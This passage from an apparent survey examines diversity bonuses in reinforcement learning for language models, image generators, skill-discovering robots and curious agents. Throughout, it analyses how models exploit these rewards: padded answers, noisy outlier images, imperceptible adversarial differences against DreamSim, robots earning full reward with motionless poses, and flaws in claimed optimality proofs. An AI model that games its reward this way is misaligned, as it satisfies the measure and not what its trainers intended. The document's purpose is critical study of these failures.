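A correctness gate would not have stopped the model that wrote about Gretchen, because its answer was correct. The formulas in the extra problem would also have counted toward equational diversity. Hu and colleagues don't report this kind of padding, and there is some evidence against it. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rank the answers of five models by criteria that included relevance and efficiency, and DIVER's answers came first in 76.4% of cases. Padded answers would presumably have ranked lower.

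#### The claim that the best policy stays the same

Hu and colleagues also claim that their bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They rely on potential-based reward shaping, a known technique in which the trainer gives every state a score and adds each change in that score to the model's reward. The model gains reward when it reaches a high-scoring state and loses that reward when it leaves. Because these gains and losses cancel, the technique can guide learning without changing which policy is best.

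In DIVER the score is the diversity $d$ of the text written so far. If $x_t$ is the answer after $t$ tokens, the payments over a whole answer of $T$ tokens add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(d(x_{t+1}) - d(x_t)\big) = d(x_T) - d(x_0) = d(x_T)$$

because the prompt alone has a diversity of 0. Hu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since they only need to score finished answers. But it also means that the model never pays back the last bonus. The cancellation works for answers that end only if the final state has a score of 0, and here it has the full diversity score. The total reward is the same as with a plain diversity bonus, which, as Hu and colleagues themselves warn, can change the optimal policy.

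The diversity bonus can change which answers are optimal. For example, two correct answers with diversity 0.6 and 0.2 both earn 1 without the bonus, so a policy may choose either. With the bonus they earn 1.06 and 1.02, and only the first is optimal. The theorem also assumes that diversity is a fixed score for each state, but an answer's diversity depends on the seven others in its group.

The small size of the bonus gives a weaker guarantee. A policy that is always right but never varied gets an average reward of 1. A policy that always gets the largest bonus must be right about 94% of the time to match it, because $0.94 \times 1.065 \approx 1$. The bonus can therefore make up for losing at most about six correct answers in a hundred.

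Hu and colleagues accept the theorem but still worry about exploitation, because the theorem covers only the best policy and a model may learn other behavior before reaching it. Correct answers to hard problems are rare, while diversity is easy to produce, so a model may learn to pursue diversity long before it can solve the problems. They added the cap, the decreasing weight and the gate for this reason.

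#### More accurate but less diverse

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DIVER averaged 43.1 on six mathematics tests. A comparison model given the same training without the diversity bonus averaged 40.7. Both were trained with the higher limit on probability increases that Rastogi and colleagues used for Magistral. With 32 attempts per problem, the DIVER model averaged 70.5 and the comparison model 67.6.

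Greater diversity doesn't explain the improvement. The comparison model's answers were more diverse than DIVER's on all four measures Hu and colleagues computed, including textual diversity (0.81 against 0.70) and similarity of embeddings (0.84 against 0.88, where lower means more diverse). Two other methods produced less diverse answers than DIVER and also scored lower. An earlier experiment does support a benefit from diversity. Hu and colleagues had a model write twice as many answers as they needed, then trained one copy on the most diverse half and another on the least diverse half. The first copy scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. These results suggest that variety helps when it consists of different correct solutions, which the gate favors.

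### Multiplying reward by diversity

Some trainers use a softer gate, multiplying an answer's reward by its diversity, so a worthless answer gets no reward however unusual it is. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) show in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that this method can still favor a worse model over a better one.

Suppose a problem has one correct solution and the model writes eight answers, $m$ of them correct. Each correct answer earns the share of the other seven that differ from it, so the group earns

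$$m \cdot \frac{8 - m}{7}$$

If all eight answers are correct, the group earns 0, and if four are correct, it earns 2.29, the maximum. The model earns the most by being wrong half the time, because its wrong answers make the correct ones look unusual.

According to GX-Chen and colleagues, two methods from 2026, by Hamid and colleagues and by Orney and colleagues, multiply the average reward of a group of answers by the group's diversity, for instance the number of distinct answers divided by the size of the group. This has a similar flaw. Suppose there are two good answers, each with a reward of 1, and one bad answer with a reward of 0. If the model writes four answers, choosing between the two good ones with equal probability, the group scores 0.47 on average. If exactly one of the four is the bad answer and the rest are chosen as before, the average score rises to 0.52, because the gain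 in diversity outweighs the lost reward.

DQO and DIVER add the bonus instead of multiplying by it, which distorts the ranking less if the weight is small. GX-Chen and colleagues object that the right weight depends on the scale of the rewards, and that too low a weight produces no variety while too high a weight produces bad answers. Chen and colleagues' results on Dolly illustrate the problem with high weights, although a fairly wide range of weights worked there.

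### Variety from uncertainty about the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose dropping the diversity measure altogether. In their view a model should vary its answers because nobody knows exactly which answer is best. Different users may want different things from the same prompt, or the reward model may be wrong. Their method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over several reward functions. The model writes $n$ answers, each reward function counts only the answer it rates highest, and training maximizes the average over the reward functions:

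$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\max_{1 \le i \le n} R(x_i)\Big]$$

Suppose half the people who ask for a city want only Budapest, the other half want only Hanoi, and the model writes two answers. If it always names Budapest, it satisfies half of the people and scores 0.5. If it names each of the two cities half the time, the score is $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$, the chance that a given person's city appears at least once. If it divides its answers between Budapest and a third city that nobody wants, the score is only 0.375, so variety raises the score only when it satisfies more people.

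In general, if the model gives the answer that satisfies group $i$ with probability $p_i$, at least one of $n$ independent answers satisfies that group with probability $1 - (1-p_i)^n$. Each increase in $p_i$ adds less than the one before, so with $m$ equally large groups the best policy gives each group's answer a probability of $1/m$. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this for any $n$ of at least 2. With a single reward function, the model can again get the full reward by repeating one answer.

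When groups differ in size, the best policy can leave out the answer a small group wants. If 60%, 30% and 10% of people want three different answers, the best policy with $n = 2$ answers per prompt gives those answers probabilities of 67%, 33% and 0%. With $n = 8$, the probabilities are 41%, 35% and 24%. The number of answers per prompt determines how much of the variety survives, much as the similarity table determined whether the medium bird survived.

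In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues gave a small network two opposite rewards. One favored sequences in which every number had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favored the opposite parity. Ordinary training averages the two rewards, which cancel, so the network learned nothing, and a multiplicative diversity bonus didn't help. With ROSA, the network learned to produce both kinds of sequence, each about half the time.

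In one test, a 2-billion-parameter language model was trained on mathematics problems with four reward functions. Each rewarded only correct answers within its own range of lengths, the shortest being under 400 characters and the longest 4,000 to 40,000. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems as ordinary training.

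The trainers chose length as the dimension of variety, and the model's answers varied in length. The theory guarantees only one good answer for each reward function, so the model could satisfy all four by writing a single solution at four lengths. A reward for correct answers of more than 4,000 characters would also go to Gretchen's 110 followed by several pages of filler. Someone who wants different methods of solution must write reward functions that distinguish them, which is about as hard as writing a distance that does.

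ROSA has a clearer advantage when it is uncertain which reward is right. GX-Chen and colleagues gave each problem eight automatic judges, each with its own target answer, and made only six, three or one of them correct without telling the model which. ROSA handled the errors better than ordinary training, and better than methods that use the lowest judge's score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. But the theory suggests that if eight equally trusted judges all had different target answers and only one were right, the best policy would give the right answer one time in eight. That policy is much more useful to someone who can sample many answers and check them than to someone who asks once.

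A third method from 2026, by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, starts from several quality scores, such as brevity and detail, and combines them with random weights. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its objective is a special case of theirs. The main practical difference is that the model writes all its answers one after another in a single response, so later answers can take earlier ones into account. GX-Chen and colleagues say it is still disputed whether this makes language models' answers more varied.

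## Rewarding an image generator for varied pictures

Image generators also start to repeat themselves when trainers fine-tune them on a reward, and a diversity bonus is again a common remedy. The bonus usually depends on distances between embeddings from another network, so a picture can get it by being badly drawn or, in principle, by differing from the others in ways no viewer would notice.

### Why fine-tuning makes the pictures alike

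A diffusion model turns random static into a picture over a few dozen steps. At each step, a network uses the text prompt to help estimate which part of the image is noise, and the model removes a little of it. Different static leads to different pictures. To apply reinforcement learning, trainers treat each step as an action and reward the finished picture, often with a reward model's score.

Trainers usually add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, use a standard result for this objective, in which the best policy gives a picture $x$ a probability proportional to

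$$\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the picture's probability under the original model and $r(x)$ is its reward. Take two pictures that were equally likely at first, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second. With $\beta = 0.01$, it becomes 22,000 times as likely.

The penalty also weakens as variety disappears, because it acts only on pictures that the model still produces. If the model stops drawing dogs from the side, the training samples no longer include that view and so provide no signal to restore it.

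### Average distance and nearest neighbor

Liu and colleagues' method, DRIFT, compares 8 or 24 pictures made for the same prompt. Each picture's bonus is its average squared distance from the others, measured between their DreamSim embeddings. DreamSim combines the embeddings of three image networks, and its developers tuned it on people's judgments of which pictures look alike.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each picture's distance to its nearest neighbor in the group, with embeddings from an image network called DINOv3. This rule gives every copy a score of 0, whereas averaging can favor copies of two very different pictures over several moderately different ones, as it did for points in the square and for cities.

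Neither rule considers quality. A picture full of noise is far from all the others, and both rules give it the highest score.

### Outliers that earn diversity credit

Liu and colleagues warn that noisy or low-quality pictures outside the range the model should produce can get exaggerated diversity scores, and that training may then move toward pictures that are varied but poor. To counter this, they cap the diversity bonus, at 1 in their main experiments.

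The cap may have little effect. Suppose seven decent pictures have squared distances of 0.4 from one another, and a noisy eighth is at 1.5 from each of them. Before the cap, the noisy picture's bonus is 1.5 and the others get 0.56 each. DRIFT computes a separate advantage for diversity using GRPO's rule, which depends only on relative differences within the group. The noisy picture's advantage is therefore 2.65 whether or not the cap lowers its bonus to 1. A cap of 0.5 would remove that advantage, but it would also remove all reward for diversity in this group, because every picture would get the same bonus.

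The experiments roughly agree. When the cap was too low, most bonuses reached it early in training and the model's pictures quickly became less varied. A cap of 1 gave steadier training than a cap of 2, but the cap affected stability more than the final result.

The weight of the bonus offers more protection, but only if the reward model gives the noisy picture a low score. Liu and colleagues multiply the diversity advantage by 0.5 for this model before adding it to the advantage from the reward. If the noisy picture is also the only one with a low reward, the total is −2.65 + 1.32 ≈ −1.32, and training makes such pictures rarer. If the reward model gives it an average score, the total is +1.32, and training makes them more common.

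DRIFT also discards outliers before training. For each prompt the model draws sixteen pictures, and the trainer keeps the eight that lie closest together in DreamSim's embedding space. At equal reward, the resulting model was 9% to 31% more diverse, depending on the measure, than one trained on widely separated pictures. In the DIVER experiments on text, by contrast, training on the most diverse half of the answers worked better. One possible reason for the difference is that outliers among pictures are more often failures. In support of this, Liu and colleagues report that closely grouped pictures tend to have higher average rewards than widely separated ones.

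### What DRIFT gained, and on which measures

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available generator, which Liu and colleagues trained on the names of 45 common animals. The last row shows reward-only training with the diversity bonus added, but without the selection of pictures. All distances are averages between pictures for the same prompt.

| Model | DreamSim distance | CLIP distance | Recall | Vendi Score | Reward |
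|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.748 | 0.268 | 1.00 | 79.0 | 0.27 |
| Reward only | 0.380 | 0.111 | 0.20 | 36.9 | 0.59 |
| GARDO | 0.457 | 0.126 | 0.27 | 42.1 | 0.62 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.143 | 0.30 | 44.9 | 0.92 |

The bonus recovers about half of the DreamSim distance that training for reward alone removed, but less than a fifth of the lost Vendi Score. The gain in DreamSim distance is the least informative because the model trained for it. CLIP isn't an independent check either, since it is one of the three networks that DreamSim combines.

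Recall estimates how much of the original model's variety remains. A sphere around each new picture extends to that picture's tenth-nearest neighbor among the new pictures, and recall counts how many of the original model's pictures fall inside at least one sphere. An outlier has distant neighbors, so its sphere is large and may contain pictures that look nothing like it. Recall can therefore overstate variety in the case Liu and colleagues warn about.

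With a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, recall gained more than the measure DRIFT was trained on. It was 81% higher on average than with the rival methods, although it rose only from about 0.10 to 0.17. These mixed results suggest that much of DRIFT's added variety is real, but they don't show exactly how much. Liu and colleagues say that the pictures differ in appearance, pose and composition, not just in texture or color, but they support this with example pictures rather than ratings by people.

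They also give a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but it has the same gap as the proof for DIVER, because the finished picture keeps its full diversity score and the bonuses never cancel out.

### Paying only pictures that are already good

GARDO limits the bonus with a quality gate, as DIVER does for text. If $A_i$ is a picture's advantage from the reward and $d_i$ is its distance to its nearest neighbor, the new advantage is

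$$A_i\, d_i \ \text{ if } A_i > 0, \qquad A_i \ \text{ otherwise}$$

A noisy picture with a below-average reward gains nothing from being unusual. He and colleagues multiply instead of adding a bonus so that they don't have to choose a weight for it.

As written, the rule mostly reduces the advantage of good, ordinary pictures, although the paper describes it as amplifying the advantage of good, unusual ones. In the paper's tables, the original model's average distance between pictures is 21.84, presumably in hundredths, since cosine distance can't exceed 2. Nearest neighbors are closer than average, so a typical good picture keeps less than a quarter of its advantage, and an exact copy keeps none.

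GARDO makes two other changes. It penalizes departure from the original model only for the roughly 10% of pictures whose reward looks suspiciously high compared with the scores of two other networks. It also regularly updates the model used as the reference for that penalty. He and colleagues tested the bonus by removing it and keeping the other two changes. One task (GenEval) rewards pictures that show the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions, and the other rewards correctly spelled text. HPSv3 is a preference score that the model did not train on.

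| Task and training | Task score | Diversity | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: before training | 0.63 | 21.84 | 9.70 |
| Reward only | 0.95 | 15.60 | 6.73 |
| GARDO without the bonus | 0.95 | 19.98 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 9.27 |
| Text: before training | 0.58 | 21.84 | 9.70 |
| Reward only | 0.93 | 18.15 | 8.11 |
| GARDO without the bonus | 0.91 | 19.89 | 9.22 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 21.60 | 9.75 |

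The bonus raised diversity on both tasks without lowering the task score, and the preference score rose too. The gain may depend on the training algorithm. With DiffusionNFT instead, GARDO's diversity was only 14.57, compared with 13.87 for the ordinary penalty and 21.84 before training.

The diversity column is computed from the same DINOv3 embeddings as the bonus, so it would have risen just as much if training had produced pictures that differ only in those embeddings. The rise in HPSv3 is evidence that the pictures did not get worse, but HPSv3 is a preference score for single pictures, so it can't show that four of them differ.

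The gate also can't screen out flaws that the reward misses. Suppose four of eight pictures of a shop spell its name correctly, and one of those four is covered in visual noise. If the ordinary three each have a nearest-neighbor distance of 0.1 and the noisy one has 0.6, the noisy picture gets six times the advantage of each of the others. He and colleagues found that training for spelling alone does lead to noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. GARDO's selective penalty may catch the noisy picture, since two other networks would probably give it low scores.

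### Keeping variety without a bonus

A trainer can also try to preserve variety without putting a diversity measure in the objective, so the model has no such measure to exploit. Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, update only 5 of the 20 denoising steps at first and add more in stages. They argue that updating every step from the start gives training more ways to narrow the model's range. During training they also follow several versions of each picture, dropping the unpromising ones and branching from the promising ones.

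Their main diversity measure is the Inception Score. It is high when an image classifier assigns each picture confidently to a category and different pictures to different categories. Its minimum is 1, and nearly all their results lie between 1.25 and 1.35. Changes in pose or background that don't alter the category barely affect it, so for one set of prompts they also use the average LPIPS distance between 24 pictures for the same prompt. LPIPS compares two pictures by the internal activations of an image network.

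Inception Score and LPIPS distance can rank the same methods differently. A method that adjusts the model only while it generates pictures had the highest Inception Score, 1.315 against 1.304 for iADD, but a lower LPIPS distance, 0.753 against 0.769. DanceGRPO, which trains for reward without iADD's changes, scored 1.275 and 0.762. Neupane and colleagues did not train on either measure, so iADD's small gains are harder to explain as exploitation than gains on a trained measure would be. They also asked 40 people to choose the best picture from four methods, and iADD's were chosen more often than those of two rival training methods. Participants saw only one picture per method for each prompt, so the study tested quality but not variety.

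### Pictures that are far apart only according to the measure

Changing a picture too slightly for people to notice can also greatly alter a neural network's output. To find such a change, an attacker computes how the output responds to each pixel, moves all pixels slightly in the most effective direction, and repeats this while keeping the total change below a limit.

*R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that measures built on neural networks inherit this weakness along with the networks' useful features, and offers a version of LPIPS trained to resist it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested the weakness with a reference picture and two distorted versions of it. The attack alters the version that the measure rates as closer to the reference, and succeeds if the measure then rates the other version as closer and people can't see the change.

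*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) attacks DreamSim, the measure that DRIFT later used as its bonus. It shows pairs of pictures that look identical to a person but that DreamSim rates as far apart as pictures of different things. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three color values per pixel, each from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each value by 0.0013, a third of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

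Ghazanfari and colleagues then built a replacement whose distances provably can't change by more than the size of the attack, so an optimizer would have to alter the pixels by at least 0.5 in total to gain 0.5 in distance. This limits the exploit but doesn't eliminate it, because people can't see a change of 0.5 either.

### Whether diversity training finds such pictures

An attacker has an advantage over a generator in training because it can change each pixel directly and use the measure's gradient to choose the changes. DRIFT and GARDO give the generator only a score for each finished picture, so it would have to produce a pattern that raises the score by chance before training could reinforce it. That makes invisible differences less likely, but not impossible. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier hypothesis that methods with access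 to the reward's gradient are more prone to exploiting the reward. It also found that generators trained by reinforcement learning still consistently exploited their rewards, producing unrealistic pictures full of visual artifacts.

*It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with gradients. It leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting static by following the gradient of a diversity measure back through the generator. For sets of four pictures from SDXL-Turbo, the Vendi Score rose from 2.00 to the maximum of 4.00, with no variation between prompts. A score of 4 means that the four pictures have nothing in common as measured by their embeddings. A viewer would hardly agree, since all four depict the same prompt.

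The variety was still partly real. DreamSim distance, which Harrington and colleagues did not optimize in this experiment, rose from 0.26 to 0.46, and they report that people's judgments of diversity agreed with their measures. It probably helped that the pictures had to come from the unchanged generator, that a penalty kept the static's overall strength typical, and that the objective included a quality score. The kind of variety still depended on the measure, since maximizing color differences produced different sets from maximizing distances between embeddings.

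Neither Liu and colleagues nor He and colleagues report invisible differences between their trained models' pictures, but neither group describes a test that would detect them. Liu and colleagues warn about visible noise but don't report how often it occurred. Blurring or shifting pictures slightly tends to disrupt fine pixel patterns but leave differences in pose intact, so a trainer could do this to the finished pictures and compute their diversity again. If the score fell sharply, part of the variety had existed only in the embeddings.

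## Simulated robots rewarded for learning distinguishable skills

Image generators received a diversity bonus on top of a reward for good pictures, but in unsupervised skill discovery, variety is the whole goal. The agent, here the program that controls a simulated robot, gets no task. It learns a set of behaviors, called skills, each paired with a code such as a number from 1 to 10. People can later reuse the skills for real tasks, for example by training a controller to choose which skill to run next.

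### A reward for being recognizable

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, the method that much later work extends or criticizes. Before each run, the computer draws one of $N$ equally likely codes $z$, and the robot acts on that code throughout. At every step, a classifier looks at the robot's state $s$, such as its joint angles and speeds, and gives each code a probability $q(z \mid s)$. The robot gets more reward when the classifier gives the correct code a high probability. Meanwhile, the classifier learns to identify the code from the state.

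The reward comes from the mutual information between states and codes:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

The first term is the entropy of the codes, which stays at $\ln N$ because they are equally likely. The second is the uncertainty about the code that remains after seeing the state. It equals the average of $-\ln p(z \mid s)$, where $p(z \mid s)$ is the true probability that code $z$ led to state $s$.

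Computing that probability exactly is impractical, so the classifier's estimate $q$ takes its place. This can only lower the result. Suppose two codes have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in some state. A classifier that reports exactly these has an average log probability of $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. One that reports 0.6 and 0.4 gets $0.8 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 = -0.59$. In general,

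$$I(S;Z) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)\big]$$

where $p(z) = 1/N$. DIAYN uses the expression in brackets as the reward at each step.

Fixing the codes' probabilities keeps training from concentrating on a few skills. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned the probabilities and drew the more varied skills more often, so only those kept improving. When Eysenbach and colleagues tested it, its effective number of skills soon dropped to a handful.

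### Why ten postures score as well as ten ways of running

With ten codes, the reward is $\ln q + \ln 10$, where $q$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the right code. The reward is 0 at chance ($q = 0.1$), 2.20 nats at $q = 0.9$, and at most $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats, at $q = 1$.

Suppose the robot stands still at one of ten heights, 2 millimeters apart, and wobbles with a standard deviation of 0.2 millimeters. The boundary between two neighboring heights is five standard deviations from each, so a good classifier makes a mistake less than once in a million steps. The robot gets a reward of 2.30, which is as much as it could get for ten styles of running. The reward would be the same if all the distances, including the wobble, were a thousand times larger, because mutual information doesn't depend on scale.

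Standing still can earn more total reward than running. In a 200-step episode, a robot that reaches its posture in 5 steps receives the full reward for the other 195, or 449 nats. If the classifier needs 50 steps to tell ten runners apart, each runner receives the full reward for only 150 steps, or 345 nats.

Eysenbach and colleagues recognized that a slight difference is enough to make skills distinguishable but not meaningfully diverse. They therefore added an entropy bonus, which rewards the robot for acting randomly. If each skill acts as randomly as possible, the skills have to move apart to remain recognizable. But the necessary gap depends on how much the robot wobbles, not on which differences matter to people. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has eight leg joints, so even two clearly separate settings per joint would give it 256 distinguishable postures.

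Eysenbach and colleagues prove that two skills that split a grid of squares evenly reach the highest possible diversity score for a pair, $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Two skills that stay in neighboring squares by pushing against a wall also reach it. The entropy bonus favors the even split, but it can be weak. With four possible moves and the weight of 0.1 that Eysenbach and colleagues used for robots, it adds at most $0.1 \times \ln 4 = 0.14$.

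### What the robots learned

Eysenbach and colleagues reported that HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to run forward and backward and do flips, and that Ant learned to jump and walk in curves, though never in a straight line. But Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that DIAYN taught Ant only postures. Both robots ended up closer to their starting state when trained with DIAYN or a similar method, DADS, than when acting at random. Further training also made both methods do worse on a task in which HalfCheetah had to jump hurdles. The Ant tests used continuous codes instead of numbered ones, which may explain part of the disagreement.

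The problem persists in recent work. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with 100 codes, varied the classifier's inputs, and measured how much of the range of speeds, turning rates and tilts the skills covered.

| What the classifier saw | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Speed and turning rate | 42.9% |
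| Speed, turning rate and tilt | 49.6% |
| All of these and the joints | 22.2% |
| Three classifiers: one for speed and turning rate, one for tilt, one for the joints | 58.7% |

The reward rose fastest when a single classifier received all the state information, but most of the skills learned this way were motionless poses. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking. The classifier could easily tell poses apart by their joint angles, so the reward gave the robot little incentive to move.

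Using three classifiers helps because the robot's reward is the average of their scores. With 100 codes, the maximum reward is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. If all the skills stand still, the classifier that receives only speeds can do no better than chance and contributes 0, so the average is at most 3.1. To reach the maximum, the skills must differ in speed too, but the differences can be small. The coverage score also leaves out the joints and treats each quantity separately, so a robot could score well without combining a high speed with a steep tilt.

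### Paying for distance

Park and Choi's group proposed LSD, which rewards distance as well as recognizability. Each code $z$ is an arrow, and a network $\phi$ turns every state into a point in the same space as the arrows. The reward for a step is

$$\big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)\cdot z$$

which is large when the point moves far in the arrow's direction. As with DIVER's bonus, the intermediate terms cancel over a whole run and leave $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))\cdot z$. On its own this would be easy to inflate, because $\phi$ could place two nearly identical states far apart. LSD therefore requires, for any two states $x$ and $y$,

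$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y)\rVert \le \lVert x - y\rVert$$

If the state were just a position in meters and the arrow had length 1, a robot that shifted by 2 millimeters would earn at most 0.002, and one that ran 10 meters could earn 10, while DIAYN could give both the full 2.30 at every step. But this distance-based reward depends only on the difference between the first and last states, so a robot that runs a lap and returns to exactly its starting state earns nothing overall.

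Park and colleagues counted the squares of floor that each method's skills visited in 200 runs. LSD's skills visited the most squares on both Ant and a simulated humanoid, even compared with methods whose classifiers received only the robot's position. With sixteen numbered codes, Ant learned five ways of moving around, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

They also tested the methods on a point that moves in a plane. With goals up to 10 units from the center in each direction, LSD reached all of them and DIAYN reached 41%. With goals up to 80 units away, LSD reached 92% and DIAYN 5%. Part of this gap arises because LSD's codes stand for directions, which can be followed from anywhere, while DIAYN's stand for places, which makes a distant goal hard to specify.

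The distance reward also had a loophole that let the robot earn most of the reward with a single behavior. Suppose two skills have codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both make the robot run to the same spot 10 meters away. If $\phi$ places that spot at (7.07, 7.07), each skill earns 7.07, compared with at most 10 each for running in different directions. Park and colleagues closed the loophole by choosing codes that average to zero, here (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Two skills that end in the same state then earn zero on average.

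### Which distance

LSD measures ordinary distance between lists of state readings, and a robot arm can increase that distance without doing anything useful. In the simulated task FetchPush, an arm stands over a table with an object on it. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that LSD moved only the gripper and joints, not the object. The distance counts the gripper's position and the object's position equally, and the gripper is easier to move.

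Their own method, CSD, treats a change as large if the current skills rarely produce it. For a single quantity, it measures the size of a change as the squared deviation from the expected value, divided by the usual variance. If the gripper's movement has a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, moving it 2 centimeters more than expected counts as 1. If the object's movement has a standard deviation of only 0.1 centimeters, the same shift counts as 400. This comes close to rewarding surprise, and the arm did learn to push the object in many directions. As the arm gets better at pushing, pushes become more common and count for less.

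Camera images cause a different problem, because the distance between two lists of pixel values is a poor measure of how differently two robots behave. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead measures distance as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. States one step apart may then be at most 1 apart under $\phi$. With arrows of length 1, a run of 200 steps therefore earns at most 200, and a posture that takes ten steps to reach earns at most 10.

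The METRA paper compared its method with eleven earlier ones in five environments. Only METRA learned to move around in the two environments where the robot, four-legged in one and humanoid in the other, saw only camera images. In these tests, the floor was colored so that the images would show where the robot was. On a plain floor, running might have looked much like staying in place.

Choosing to measure distance in steps is also a judgment about which differences matter. Two empty spots on a plain may be 200 steps apart, while waving a hand and pressing an emergency stop may be ten steps apart. Park and colleagues acknowledge that when going from one state to another is quicker than going back, METRA uses the shorter time. It would therefore treat an intact vase and a broken one as close together, because knocking the vase off a table takes only a few steps, even though undoing it is impossible.

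METRA's listed skills include a backflip. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024), a paper on teaching robots desirable skills, treats flipping and rolling as hazards that can damage a robot. Its method learned from videos of running and videos of rolling or flipping, and it avoided the hazardous behaviors better than METRA did. Giving METRA an additional hand-written reward for running without flips didn't fully produce the intended behavior on HalfCheetah.

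### Whether distance was the key

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute the explanation for METRA's success. They show that METRA's training of $\phi$ approximately maximizes a lower bound on mutual information, and that the robot's reward equals a mutual-information term plus an exploration bonus. In practice, METRA also enforces its limit of 1 only on average, so some steps can exceed it if others fall below it. Their simpler method, contrastive successor features, drops the distance constraint and performs about as well as METRA on six tasks.

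This weakens the claim that researchers had to abandon mutual information, but it doesn't show that DIAYN's objective is enough. Zheng and colleagues find that the exploration term is important. On either account, the robot needs a reward for more than being recognizable.

### Skill discovery in 2025 and 2026

Distance-based methods remain common. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) still uses the same reward as LSD and METRA, and *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) points out that each choice of distance in the constraint gives a different skill-discovery method. Much recent work therefore tries to build human judgment into the distance. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) has a language model describe states and measures the distance between embeddings of the descriptions. According to *COLLIE* (2026), the method in *Do's and Don'ts* uses the output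 of a classifier trained on the videos that people chose as its distance. That distance is explicitly based on what people want, so the robot's variety depends on how well the videos convey it.

*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) limits what skills change by training each one to control one chosen part of the environment. It reports that penalizing mutual information between the skill and everything else doesn't reliably prevent side effects. If every skill breaks a vase, for example, the broken vase doesn't reveal which skill was used, so the mutual information and the penalty are both zero.

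*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that two skills can be distinct while neither has a clear meaning. It trains skills through games and compares them with skills from DIAYN, DADS and METRA. A language model describes a video of each skill, and the score is the average distance between embeddings of the descriptions. The new method scored about twice as high as the best of those three methods on Ant and a humanoid robot, and 28% higher on a robot arm. None of the three was trained to maximize this score. Because the score is an average distance, it can be higher for skills grouped in a few clusters than for skills spread evenly.

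Another option is to have the agent learn skills while it works on a task. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), an agent called Wayfarer learns its skills while pursuing a goal in the game, and its choices determine the experience it learns them from. This reduces the need to decide in advance which differences will matter, but it requires a task, which unsupervised skill discovery was meant to avoid needing.

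## A curious agent and a screen of random noise

Curiosity methods reward an agent for prediction errors, unlike skill discovery, which rewards a robot for behaviors that a classifier or a distance measure can distinguish. At each step the agent predicts what it will see next, and the worse its prediction, the higher its reward. Researchers expect this to make the agent seek out varied experience, because it can already predict familiar places. But random noise also keeps the reward high, because the agent can't learn to predict it.

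### Prediction error as a reward

A curious agent trains a model alongside its policy. The model takes the current observation $x_t$, such as a frame of a video game, and the agent's action $a_t$, and assigns probabilities to what may come next. The reward is the surprise at what actually comes:

$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is an embedding of the observation. If the model assumes normally distributed errors with fixed variance, the reward depends only on the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one.

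In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used that squared distance to train agents in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two robot tasks and two mazes. In the games and robot tasks, the agents received no score and no signal that a game had ended. Burda and colleagues removed the end signal because it leaks information about the goal. In some Atari games, for example, an agent can get a high score when its only reward is 1 for every step it survives.

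They compared four ways of representing what the agent sees:

- *Pixels*: the raw image.
- *Random features*: the output of a network that keeps its random starting weights.
- *Autoencoder features*: the output of a network that learns to compress images.
- *Inverse dynamics features*: the output of a network that learns to guess which action the agent took from the observations before and after it.

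Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Agents with inverse dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features in 70%. Random play is easy to beat, but some curious agents came close to agents trained on the score. In a larger run on Super Mario Bros., the agent discovered 11 levels. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

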